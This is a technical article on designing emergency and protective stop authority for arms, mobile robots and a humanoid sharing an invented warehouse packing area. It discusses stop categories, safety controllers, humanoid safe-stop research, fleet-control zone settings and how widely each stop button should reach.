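# Designing veto authority among robots that share a physical workspace

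## What a veto is and how robots are stopped

A veto is the power to keep a robot from moving, or to stop it once it moves. Someone or something must have that power when robots and people work in the same space. A worker who can press the red button on a machine has a veto, as does a laser scanner that halts a vehicle when somebody steps in front of it, or traffic software that keeps a vehicle out of an occupied aisle. Factories have used such devices for decades, mostly around a single robot behind a fence. When several robots share a floor with each other and with people, a designer must also decide which people and machines should have a veto, and over which robots.

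### An example: the packing area

The example here is a warehouse packing area, which is invented but made up of ordinary parts. It has two robot arms bolted to the floor. Arm A moves goods from plastic totes into cartons, and arm B closes the cartons and stacks them on a pallet. Three mobile robots bring the totes and take the pallets away. A humanoid robot fetches goods that are too awkward for a tote. Central software called fleet control gives the mobile robots their orders and manages traffic. The two people who work in the area are a packer, who fills fragile orders by hand at a bench near arm B, and a technician, who clears jams and teaches the arms new movements.

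The floor has four zones, each with its own rules of entry and movement: the arm cell, the docking zone, the packer's bench and the aisle. The arm cell holds both arms and a transfer table between them. A fence with a gate closes two sides of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anything crossing it) closes the side facing the bench. Laser scanners cover the fourth side, which opens onto the docking zone, where mobile robots stand while the arms load and unload them. All wheeled and foot traffic uses the aisle.

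Both arms can reach the transfer table, where the humanoid also puts things down, and both can reach over a docked mobile robot. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes how, where robots' reaches overlap, one robot can hit a worker who is busy with another or trap the worker between the two.

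No single standard covers every robot on this floor. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for robot cells, is written for machines like arms A and B and excludes the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. Other standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, therefore cover how the three mobile robots drive. The humanoid does not clearly fit ISO's definition of an industrial robot, which is a manipulator fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform.

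### Four powers

People often use the word "control" for four different powers over a robot: stopping a movement, refusing a movement in advance, lifting a stop, and ordering movement. The first two are vetoes. For example, arm B stops when the packer reaches through the light curtain, and a mobile robot stays in the aisle when fleet control withholds permission to enter the docking zone. Lifting a stop takes a deliberate act, the reset, which allows a restart but does not start anything. In the packing area, the arms' task programs and fleet control have the power to order movement.

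Accidents happen when the same action both lifts a stop and orders movement. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor's signal let the robot resume its programmed path, and it struck the worker. Turning on the power should never cause movement either, but in another OSHA case somebody accidentally tripped the power switch of an assembly robot during servicing, and the arm hit a maintenance worker's hand.

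The enabling switch on a teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming an arm, separates permission to move from the command to move. The switch has three positions, and only the middle one permits movement. If a technician standing inside the cell to teach arm A lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright, the arm stops. Holding the middle position should not start the arm by itself, because the technician must also press a motion key. However, DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, notes that the motion key's signal need not run through fail-safe electronics. A fault in that signal path could therefore set the arm moving as soon as the technician grips the enabling switch. DGUV wants training courses to mention this.

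The powers to start and stop a robot also differ in how many parties can safely hold them. Under the rule of single point of control, only one source at a time may start a robot's motion, and no other source can override it. Any number of devices can have the power to stop a robot, so Arm B can have a light curtain, a gate switch and several buttons that all halt it. Each device has its own span of control, which is the set of machines it stops.

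### The safety controller

An arm's task program is a poor place to put a veto. Technicians change it whenever the products change, and a single error or hardware fault can leave it running wrongly or not at all. DGUV judges that such a program does not normally meet the safety requirements, and that the robot needs an independent, higher-level protection system with two channels. This system, the safety controller, carries out stops whatever the task program is doing.

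Suppose the packer reaches through the light curtain for a dropped roll of tape while arm B swings a carton towards the pallet. The packer's hand interrupts a beam, and the curtain switches off two output signals, which run on separate wires to the safety controller. Two processors in the controller read the signals and compare their results. Either processor can trigger the stop, even if the other has a fault. Their outputs go to the robot's protective-stop input, which is for external safeguards and is separate from the emergency-stop input.

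The drives, the power electronics that feed the motors, now slow the arm along a set ramp while the safety electronics check its progress. Once the arm stands still, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. If the arm doesn't slow as it should, the motors lose power immediately and the brakes stop the arm. The controller uses feedback signals from the switching devices to check that they opened. The task program plays no part in the stop. It may receive a message that the arm has stopped, but arm B would stop even if the task program had crashed.

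In this chain, a robot can run only while an electrical signal is present, and losing the signal stops it. An emergency-stop button sits in a closed circuit that normally carries current. Pressing the button interrupts the current, and so does a cut cable or a dead power supply. If a stop needed a live signal instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody pressed the button and nothing happened. If a hazard were present, this failure to stop would be called a missed stop. Wireless links apply the same idea with heartbeat signals, which are regular messages whose absence triggers the stop.

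This design does not catch a short circuit by itself, because current can then bypass the open button. DGUV therefore requires protection against short circuits in the pendant's cable, such as a second channel and monitoring. The design also causes false stops, when no hazard is present. For example, unplugging a pendant halts the entire system unless the builder adds a temporary bypass. DGUV recommends a time limit on that bypass because people may jam the bypass button for convenience.

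The unpowered state is not always safe either. Some gate locks release when the power fails, which frees anyone trapped inside but also lets people reach a machine that may still be slowing to a stop. DGUV advises against these locks where power cuts are frequent and dangerous movements take a long time to stop.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers robots themselves, has separate clauses for three stopping functions, including the emergency stop and the protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, using a red actuator on a yellow background. A safeguard such as the light curtain triggers a protective stop without anyone having to notice the danger first. The packer may cause dozens of protective stops in a shift without ever pressing the emergency button.

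The "normal" stop is for routine shutdowns, such as at the end of a shift. It must also be safe, so arm B should not drop its carton when the technician shuts it down. People who have no other convenient way to halt a machine will use the emergency stop. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, the 2025 editions call for a normal stop partly to reduce this misuse.

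The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 legal weight in September 2026. Machinery built to them is now presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover in the EU's Machinery Directive. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the motors, not by who or what triggers the stop.

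| Stop category | Drive power while the arm slows | Drive power at rest | What holds the arm still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off | Brakes |
| 1 | On | Off | Brakes |
| 2 | On | On | Motors |

An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1. A protective stop may also use category 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill.

Modern drives usually remove power by safe torque off. The drive stays connected to the mains, but a safety circuit blocks the switching signals the drive needs to turn the motor, so the motor can no longer produce torque. A category 0 stop applies safe torque off immediately, and a category 1 stop applies it after the arm has slowed. Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so without brakes a moving joint would coast and a raised arm would sink. It also does not make the wiring safe to touch, which requires electrical isolation. DGUV reserves the term "emergency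 off" for this isolation.

Category 0 has the safety advantage of depending on very little, but stopping a fast arm on its mechanical brakes wears them out, and worn brakes are a hazard. Category 1 spares the brakes but relies on drive electronics that are not normally built as safety devices. If they fail during the stop, the arm could keep moving or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely because the same electronics run all day and a fault would probably show up in production. This argument is weaker for a fault that appears only under hard braking. A timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval limits the damage, and monitoring the deceleration can catch the failure earlier.

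Category 2 suits the packer's frequent reaches into the cell because arm B can resume quickly and its switching hardware wears less. However, the power stays on, so a safety function must guard against unintended movement. ISO 10218:2025 calls this function "monitored standstill", a term that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes replaces "safety-rated monitored stop". The new name is better because the function monitors a robot that is already at rest, and ISO lists it separately from the three stopping functions. If the arm moves during a monitored standstill, its power is cut immediately.

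The OSHA manual still uses the older term and cites the older US robot standard, R15.06-2012. Its successor, R15.06-2025, came out in October 2025 and adopts both parts of ISO 10218:2025.

### Performance levels

Every component from the light curtain to the brake can fail. A performance level grades how rarely the whole safety function fails dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to act when needed. ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a (the weakest) to e. Level d means an average probability of dangerous failure of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the failure rate is constant and the system runs continuously, that is one dangerous failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years.

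The dangerous failure rate of a protective stop is the sum of the rates of its parts. If the light curtain contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the drives and brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the stop has a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is inside the band for level d. Under the standard, the level also depends on the structure of the circuit, including whether it has a second channel, and on the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself.

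A designer can find the level a function needs by using the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, which takes three inputs: how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Arm B could injure the packer permanently, and the packer reaches in all day. The graph therefore gives level d if the packer could sometimes pull back in time, and level e if that is hardly possible.

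The 2011 editions of ISO 10218 required level d for nearly all safety functions. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new editions require level b for Class I robots, which have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. All other robots, including arms A and B, are Class II and need level d. For complete robot applications, ISO 10218-2 assigns a default level to each safety function, and departing from these defaults requires a more comprehensive risk assessment. A designer should treat the annex containing the defaults as binding. Umbreit describes it as informative, but ISO's own table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative.

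The defaults are level d for the protective stop but only level c for the emergency stop. This is probably because the light curtain protects the packer's hand at every reach, while the red button is a backup for when other measures have failed and someone has noticed.

A performance level covers only failures of the safety function. A stop rated at level d can still come too late if the light curtain is too close to the arm, and it won't protect a technician who has climbed in behind the beams.

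## What the robot should do when it is vetoed

A stop that works as designed can still injure someone. If the safety controller cuts the power to a humanoid in mid-stride, it falls, perhaps onto the person who triggered the stop. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it endangers nobody. For an arm bolted to the floor, that is usually a standstill with the brakes on. Other robots, and even the same arm at another moment, may need a different response.

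A robot can respond to a veto in five main ways. It can lose power immediately (stop category 0), slow down under control and then lose power (category 1), hold its position with the motors on, back away, or finish the movement.

### A humanoid in mid-stride

Suppose the humanoid is carrying a parcel along the aisle when the packer steps out in front of it. Cutting the power would be the simplest response, but it would make the robot collapse. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which isn't true of a robot that has to balance.

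Siemens researchers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work cell with an ordinary light curtain, emergency-stop button and safety controller. The usual methods can assess everything up to the stop command. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machinery, two monitored contactors (heavy-duty switches) then cut the power, with about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid cell, a wireless link and the robot's own balancing software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, so the complete stop has no performance level.

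A controlled stop avoids the collapse if the robot can reach a balanced stand. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to place that foot first. Braking too hard can topple it. Ding and colleagues broke the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successful trials are too few to estimate how often the stop fails. The robot also keeps moving while it stops. In *Emergency Stop Procedures*, Rainbow Robotics advises users of its legged robot to allow up to about 1 m on a flat floor.

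Once the humanoid stands still, it stays up only as long as its battery, sensors and balancing software keep working. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this balanced halt to stop category 1, but while the motors stay on, it looks more like category 2, which is not allowed for an emergency stop. One possible solution is for the robot to squat or sit down after stopping, then cut power in a posture from which it cannot fall far.

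Moving to a balanced stand can also be dangerous if something is in the way. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a G1 humanoid that picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. When stopped, the robot moved to an upright stance with its arms in a set posture. They simulated this stop from 12,564 moments spread evenly through the task, and 28.7% of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. In a typical failure, the legs stayed in place and the upper body hit something, because the stopping controller had no information about the surroundings. The risk peaked during picking and placing and was low during steady walking. At the transfer table, the humanoid should therefore stop its arms where they are or, if nobody is close, draw them back the way they came, rather than swing them into a set posture.

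At higher speeds, an upright stop may be impossible. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller for the G1 and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human motion, and it succeeded in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the robot's recovery limit was around 2–3 m/s. On the physical robot, the researchers inferred 28 falls in 30 attempts for the hardest of five motions, and one to three falls in 30 for each of the three easiest.

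Long and colleagues therefore added a rule for when the robot should give up on stopping upright. It attempts an upright stop only if two learned estimates of feasibility have both been favorable for five control steps in a row (0.1 seconds). Otherwise the motors switch to damping, in which the joints resist movement while the robot sinks to the floor. In a test with 16,161 stops, the rule approved only 31 of the 797 that were going to fail, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded.

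These rejections make the robot more likely to fall, so they are not conservative for a packer standing next to it, although Long and colleagues call them the conservative error. With the rule, 2,288 of the 16,161 stops end in a fall, nearly all of them damped, compared with 797 without it. On these numbers, the rule reduces harm only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed attempt to stop.

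Finishing the movement can help too, at least for a step or a turn. Long and colleagues point out that a robot that cannot stop safely now might be able to a moment later if it carries on, though their system doesn't consider this option. However, the robot keeps moving towards the packer in the meantime. Stepping back moves it away from the packer, but it must first absorb its forward momentum, and it may not have a clear view behind it.

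In the packing area, a vetoed robot should finish its current step and come to a balanced stand. Cutting its power should be a last resort, used only if the robot is already falling or its balancing software has failed. A low speed limit makes stopping safely easier. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend at most 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

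### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that must balance actively. ISO said in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots and that ISO 13482, which is for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

The new standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. As of June 2026 it was a committee draft, open to comments from committee members (stage 30.20). It must still pass later rounds of review and voting. Work on a German and European edition began in March 2026, according to *Robotics*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body.

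The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only where the public has no free access, and it excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and a separate Part 2 will cover their integration into applications such as the packing area. For now, whoever installs the humanoid has to justify its safe state in their own risk assessment.

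### Two arms holding one load

While two arms share a load, anything that stops one of them must stop both. Suppose arms A and B are lifting a long carton off the transfer table, and the light curtain stops only arm B. Arm A keeps moving while arm B holds its end of the carton still. The carton bends or tears out of a gripper, and may fall on whoever has just reached through the curtain.

Cutting the power to both arms stops them even if their motion controllers have failed, but they will not stop at the same moment. If both are moving at 0.5 m/s and one arm's brake grips 50 milliseconds later than the other's, that arm travels 25 mm further. If the carton and grippers give way by 1 mm for every 20 N, the extra 25 mm puts a force of 500 N on them. Cutting the power can also drop the carton, because a vacuum gripper without a reserve lets go when its pump loses power, whereas a spring-closed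 gripper holds on.

A controlled stop is better if both arms continue along their planned paths and slow down in step, so the distance between the grippers stays the same. This requires a common controller or closely synchronised clocks, because two arms that each follow their own braking ramp will pull against each other. If one arm fails to follow the ramp, both should lose power at once, because a strained or dropped carton is a lesser risk than an uncontrolled arm.

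Holding the carton under motor power lets the two arms even out any force left in it. However, a fault in one arm can then shift the whole weight onto the other, so the brakes are safer for a long wait. Neither arm can back away alone without dropping its end. Together they can lower the carton back onto the table, or finish the movement and set it down on the pallet. Either option avoids leaving the carton in the air, but takes several seconds and is suitable only when nobody is near. If the packer's hand is in the cell, the arms should stop with the carton in the air, and nobody should reach under it until the technician has supported it.

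### An arm pressing on a person

Suppose arm A has pinned the technician's hand against the transfer table. Cutting the power stops the motors from pushing, but the brakes then lock the arm with the hand still under it. Tension in the gears and the arm's structure can keep pressing on the hand, and the arm may sag slightly as the brakes take its weight.

When an arm has trapped someone's hand, it keeps pushing on the hand during a controlled stop. An arm that slows evenly from 250 mm/s to zero in 0.1 seconds travels another 12.5 mm, which is most of the thickness of a finger. Holding position under power can be worse. The trapped hand keeps the arm short of its target, and an ordinary position controller responds by increasing the motor torque, so the arm presses harder. A controller that limits force can avoid this by letting the arm yield.

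Only backing away frees the hand, and the best route is usually the last few centimetres in reverse, because the arm has just come through that space. But the arm could still drag a caught sleeve with it or hit a second person who has come to help, so the retreat should be short, slow and limited in force. It also needs power and a working controller, so it cannot be relied on when the arm itself is faulty. Finishing the movement makes sense only if the rest of the path leads away from the hand, and if the arm detects contact through its motor currents, that information may not be precise enough to establish this.

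If arm A can detect contact reliably, it should stop as fast as it can, retreat a few centimetres and then apply its brakes. If it cannot, or if it has a fault, its power should shut off and people will have to free the technician by hand. The section on lifting a stop describes how to do this.

### A mobile robot in front of a fire exit

Suppose the aisle runs past a fire exit, and a mobile robot is stopped in front of the door when the alarm sounds. The robot is blocking the way out, though it is not about to hit anyone. Cutting its power sets the wheel brakes, so people may be unable to push it aside. A controlled stop keeps the totes from sliding off but still leaves the door blocked. Holding position under power is slightly better, because the robot can still move once fleet control finds it a route.

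The robot can clear the door by backing away or driving on, and it should choose whichever is quicker. It should move at low speed with its scanners active. Even then, it could hit people who are hurrying out, and smoke may trigger the scanners and stop it again.

A robot with a flat battery or a failed drive cannot do either, so it is safer to keep robots from stopping there. Fleet control should let a robot pass the door only when it has free space on the other side.

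### Permission lost inside a zone

The usual interface between fleet control and mobile robots of different makes is VDA 5050, published by the German car industry's association. Version 3.0.0, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), came out in March 2026. It defines a RELEASE zone, which a robot may enter only with fleet control's permission. That permission can be a lease. If fleet control revokes it or the lease runs out before the robot has entered, the robot stays outside. For a robot already inside, the response depends on a setting of the zone called `releaseLossBehavior`, which has three possible values:

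- **STOP:** The robot stops and reports a critical error. It cannot continue its order, but it can accept a new one.
- **CONTINUE:** The robot carries on along its path. If its order ends inside the zone, it waits there for the next order.
- **EVACUATE:** The robot leaves the zone using its own evacuation behaviour.

If nobody has chosen a value, the robot stops. This default is sensible in the docking zone, where a robot that drove off could pull a tote away from under arm A, but it would be a mistake in front of the fire exit. The lease may have run out because the wireless link failed, in which case fleet control cannot send an order to move the robot. CONTINUE is not safe there either if the robot's existing order can end at the door. The exit zone therefore needs EVACUATE. The zone definition does not prescribe a route, so the installer has to check what each make of robot does under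 that setting.

Two other rules in VDA 5050 can leave a robot in front of the door. First, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the last point that fleet control has released, so that point should never be in the exit zone. Second, no robot may enter a BLOCKED zone, and a robot already inside one must stop. Declaring the exit a BLOCKED zone when the alarm sounds would therefore stop any robot that is already there. It would also cancel the evacuation, because BLOCKED overrides RELEASE where the two overlap.

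Implementers should also watch for an apparent slip in the text. A sentence in the passage on COORDINATED_REPLANNING, a different zone type, requires a robot to stop driving if it loses permission inside a RELEASE zone. Read literally, this sentence contradicts the three settings.

VDA states that the document is not a safety standard. These settings manage traffic, and a scanner that detects a person must still be able to stop an evacuating robot.

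### Withdrawn authorization

A robot can lose its permission inside a zone while it is working properly and nobody is near it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this situation from a fault or a hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorized. For example, arm A might be holding a glass bottle over the carton when fleet control cancels the order because the customer has changed it. Putting the bottle in the carton would endanger nobody, but arm A would no longer be authorized to do it.

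The reason for the veto determines how much the robot can still do. A hazard leaves little time, so the robot should stop even if that ruins the goods. After a fault, the robot may be unable to do anything complicated. If it has only lost its authorization, it usually has time for a careful exit, such as putting the bottle back in its tote. But if someone withdraws authority because they no longer trust the robot's planning software, a simple fixed program or the safety controller should carry out the exit instead of that software.

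Software can often cancel a task cleanly. A database can undo a half-finished transaction as if it had never begun. Gill-Lakhowal notes that physical actions are not "atomic" in this sense, and stopping halfway can create its own risks. A robot stopped while closing a carton leaves it half closed. Ding and colleagues likewise warn that interrupting a humanoid while it is handling something may leave the workpiece in an uncertain state.

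A vetoed robot has no authority to move unless an earlier decision covers the movement, so someone has to approve its exits before the work begins. If the robot's software could choose its own exit, it could treat the rest of the job as the exit, and the veto would have no effect. Each approval should specify the exit's path, top speed, time limit and final position. If the time runs out, the robot stops where it can do so safely.

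Some of these exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal recommends looking for them in the operating states that PackML defines for packaging machines and ISA-88 defines for batch processes, and in the positions that valves and grippers take when power fails. The designer then has to find the phases that these do not cover. Gill-Lakhowal also advises recording who approved each exit, how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. A later section covers tests that withdraw authority at random moments.

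### Responses in the packing area

The table gives a starting point for the risk assessment. A protective stop always takes priority over an exit, so if a person comes too close during an exit, the robot should switch to its hazard response. If a fault makes the listed response unreliable, the robot's power should go off, but the humanoid should stay powered until it can no longer keep its balance.

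| Robot and phase | Response to a hazard | Response to withdrawn authorization | Remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A, moving with an empty gripper | Controlled stop, then brakes | The same | The arm travels on while it slows |
| Arm A, holding an item over a carton | Controlled stop, gripper stays closed | Return the item to its tote, then stop | The gripper may drop the item |
| Either arm, pressing on a person | Fast stop, short slow retreat, then brakes | The same | Caught clothing, or a second person behind the arm |
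| Arm B, closing a carton | Controlled stop, then monitored standstill | Finish the flap in progress, then stop | A half-closed carton may spill |
| Arm B, holding a carton over the pallet | Controlled stop, gripper stays closed | Set the carton down on the pallet, then stop | The carton hangs in the air |
| Arms A and B, sharing a load | Both slow down in step, then brakes | Lower the load together onto the nearest support | The load hangs between two grippers |
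| Mobile robot, driving in the aisle | Controlled stop | Drive to the next approved waiting place | The robot may block the aisle |
| Mobile robot, in front of the fire exit | Stop for anyone in its path, leave once the path is clear | Leave the zone (EVACUATE) | A broken-down robot blocks the door |
| Mobile robot, docked under the arms | Stay put with brakes on | Stay put (STOP) until the arms have withdrawn | A tote may be only partly transferred |
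| Humanoid, picking or placing | Stop the arms where they are, keep balancing | Put the object down, draw the arms back, step away | A fall if the balancing software fails |
| Humanoid, walking | Finish the step, then a balanced stand | Walk slowly to its parking place, sit down, power off | A fall, or contact before it has stopped |

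## Who may stop whom

The designer has to decide in advance which robots each stop button stops, and who else may stop them. Suppose a packer sees robot arm A swing towards a technician and hits the nearest red button. Arm A should stop, but five other robots are working in the packing area. Arm B may be holding the other end of the same carton, while a mobile robot at the far end of the aisle has nothing to do with the danger.

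### Spans of control and task zones

The ISO 13850 standard, *Safety of machinery* (2015), makes the whole machine the default span of control for an emergency-stop button. Designers can choose smaller spans if, for example, stopping all linked machines would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, so one arm can respond to several buttons that each stop a different set of machines.

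The meaning of "the whole machine" is less obvious when several machines work together. The current edition of ISO 11161, *Safety of machinery* (2007), treats linked machines as one new machine. Taken literally, this would make all six robots the default span in the packing area. But according to the same edition, stopping the whole system can be impractical or unnecessary when people often have to inspect or adjust parts of it.

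It therefore uses task zones, spaces where people can do a particular job safely while the rest of the system may keep running. A control zone is a portion of the machinery that the control system coordinates, and its boundaries can differ from those of the task zone. If the technician clears a jam at the transfer table, the task zone is the space around the table, but the control zone has to include both arms because both can reach the table. According to the trade magazine Control Design, identifying the control zone includes identifying its gate switches, sensors, enabling devices, resets and emergency stops.

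A third edition of ISO 11161 is nearly finished. ISO registered the final draft on 18 December 2025, and its website still listed the draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. Designers may already see the edition cited as "ISO 11161 : 2025", for example in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2025), a draft for the Indian edition.

An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), fits the packing area better than the 2007 text. It explicitly allows the linked machines to be mobile. It also gives every protective device or safety function a span of control, so the designer has to define one for the light curtain as well as for the buttons. For arms A and B, ISO 10218-2:2025 has its own clauses on spans, which take precedence where they differ from the general standards.

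### How to draw a span

A span should include the machine that creates the danger and every machine that would become hazardous if it kept moving after the first had stopped. The EU's Machinery Directive similarly requires that, when machines are designed to work together, their stop controls can also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

If someone presses the emergency-stop button at the gate of the arm cell because arm A is a danger, people may go in to help once the arm stops. Arm B could hit them at the transfer table, so it belongs in the button's span, the set of machines the button stops. A mobile robot docked under arm A could drive off with a tote that the arm is still gripping, so the robot must stay where it is. The humanoid belongs in the span whenever it is at the transfer table.

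The designer then repeats the check for each machine added, until there are no more to add. For example, a docked robot that cannot leave is an obstacle for the next robot coming in. Fleet control can refuse the incoming robot entry, and that robot's own scanner will stop it if it gets too close, so the robots in the aisle can stay out of the span.

This rule gives only the minimum, because it depends on the designer knowing which machine will be the danger. From the bench, the packer might see either arm about to hit someone. The span should therefore start with every machine that a person at the button could reasonably want to stop. Under ISO 13850, designers should consider what people can see from the button, whether they could notice a hazard by sight, sound or smell, and what other hazards are nearby.

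Robots in a span can respond differently to a stop, so the responses chosen earlier for each robot still apply. Under ISO 13850, the stop must not weaken other safety functions, so some equipment, such as a magnetic clamp, may have to keep running. For the same reason, the vacuum pump of arm A's gripper should stay on if the arm is holding a heavy item over the table.

### Wide and narrow spans

The argument for wide spans is that a person in danger shouldn't have to work out which button to press. ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to weigh the effects before pressing one. According to an explanation of the Machinery Directive on the European Commission's website, a split-second reaction may be crucial, which affects how many buttons a machine needs and where they should be.

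If there are several spans, people must be able to tell at each button what it stops. ISO 13850 recommends showing this through the button's position or a pictogram, because people may not have time to read a label. A delivery driver new to the packing area cannot be expected to know where one span ends and the next begins.

Narrow spans avoid needless stoppages. Suppose each of the six robots triggers two stops an hour, and each stop lasts one minute. If a stop affects only the robot that triggered it, the packing area loses 12 robot-minutes an hour out of 360, or about 3%. If every stop halts all six robots and the stops don't overlap, it loses 72 robot-minutes, or 20%. When every stop halts every robot, the robot-minutes lost grow with the square of the number of robots.

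Stopping too much can also make people less safe. Fryman (2002) warned in *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* that operators will try to defeat an all-inclusive stop if it interferes with their work. The US robot standard of 1999 therefore required two kinds of stopping circuit. The emergency stop halted everything hazardous in the operation, while a "safety stop", triggered by a safeguard or by someone asking to enter, could be limited to a few machines on a long line.

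Emergency stops are rare enough that halting many robots at once causes little disruption. Protective stops are much more frequent, so they should halt fewer robots, provided that the sensor gives enough information about where the person is. In a two-arm cell, for example, a light curtain can stop arm B alone if the packer can only reach into arm B's part of the cell. If the packer could climb through and walk on to the transfer table, the curtain has to stop both arms, because it detects that someone has crossed but not where they go next.

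### A button on a mobile robot

The two arms always have the same neighbours, but a mobile robot may be under arm A now and at the far end of the warehouse a few minutes later. No fixed list can therefore correctly specify which machines the robot's onboard emergency-stop button should stop.

If each robot's stop button stops only that robot, it works everywhere and needs no wireless link. But if arm A pins the technician against a docked mobile robot, the nearest button is on the mobile robot, and pressing it would not stop the arm. If each button stops all six robots instead, pressing one at the far end of the warehouse halts the arms unnecessarily.

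The system could also calculate the span from the robots' positions, for example so that a stop covers everything within 3 m. However, the positions usually come from navigation software that is not built as a safety function, and an error of one metre could leave out arm A. People at the button also couldn't see which machines it would stop.

A better design lets docking determine the span of the mobile robot's stop button. When the robot docks, a plug or short-range optical link can connect the button to the cell's safety controller. The arms should not be able to reach over the robot until this connection is working, and they should stop if it breaks. While the robot is docked, its button stops the same machines as the one at the gate. Once the robot has left, the button stops only that robot. Both spans are fixed in advance, and a lamp next to the button can show which applies.

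Somebody in the aisle could still be caught between two mobile robots and be able to reach only one robot's stop button. The other robot's scanner should stop it, and fleet control can reduce the risk by keeping the robots far enough apart for a person to stand between them. Buttons on the aisle wall should stop all six robots, because bystanders are most likely to use them. The humanoid also needs a stop button far enough away that the robot can't fall on the person pressing it.

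Bostelman and Marvel (2014), researchers at the US measurement institute NIST, tested several control methods on a real robot arm mounted on a driverless vehicle. The arm and vehicle controllers had to make joint decisions about moving safely, but *Control Fusion for Safe Multi-robot Coordination* found little overlap between the standards for the two machines. In the packing area, arm A and a docked robot also need to make joint safety decisions for a few minutes at a time, so the installer has to specify how they stop together.

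### Single point of control during programming

Someone who teaches a robot a new movement often has to stand within its reach. Suppose the technician enters the cell with a teach pendant to show arm A how to pick up a new product. While the technician is inside, the pendant is the single point of control for arm A, so neither the task program nor a remote operator can start it. Fryman calls this single point of control the teacher's "primary safeguard", since the arm can move while the teacher is inside the fence.

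OSHA says the person teaching a robot should also control the associated equipment, and notes that people may activate the wrong function in large systems. While a technician teaches arm A, any arm B whose reach overlaps with it must therefore stay stopped or move only on commands from the same pendant. If a second technician taught arm B with another pendant, each would control one arm but could be hit by the other.

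Other robots can also endanger a technician in the cell. Before the technician enters, fleet control should close the docking zone to mobile robots, and the humanoid should lose permission to approach the transfer table. The technician should be able to keep both restrictions in place, for example by removing a key from a switch at the gate. Otherwise, a software error in fleet control could let a robot in while the technician is still inside.

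Even with a single point of control, the arm can move unexpectedly. At a singularity, a position where two or more of its joints line up, the arm may swing its joints quickly even though its tool hardly moves. Fryman reports that the 1999 US standard required a robot in teaching mode to stop before such a movement, warn the teacher and wait for a response. The pause gives the teacher time to step away or choose another point.

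Phones and tablets make it easy to create a second point of control by accident. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an account of the draft standard by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes a requirement meant to stop unsuitable devices from being used this way. Any portable device that can start a movement must have an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button. An app on an ordinary tablet should therefore be able to stop robots but not start them.

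### Anyone may stop, but nobody may force movement

A simple rule for dividing authority is that anyone may stop a robot, but nobody may override someone else's stop. The robot can move only when no stop is active. If a packer presses a stop button and a technician opens the gate, closing the gate does not cancel the packer's stop. ISO 13850 applies this rule to emergency stops, which override all other functions and block every start command until someone resets them by hand.

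Letting anyone stop a robot has risks because a standstill isn't always safe, but choosing each robot's stop response in advance should limit them. The rule works well for people on the floor, who can usually see the danger. Stops sent over a network need a check on who sent them, because someone in another building could halt the whole area without seeing it.

The ban on forcing movement can stand even when an arm has to move to free a trapped hand. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not prevent the release of trapped people. The arm can retreat a short distance as part of the stop, or people can release the brakes and move it by hand, so no one needs the power to order it back to work.

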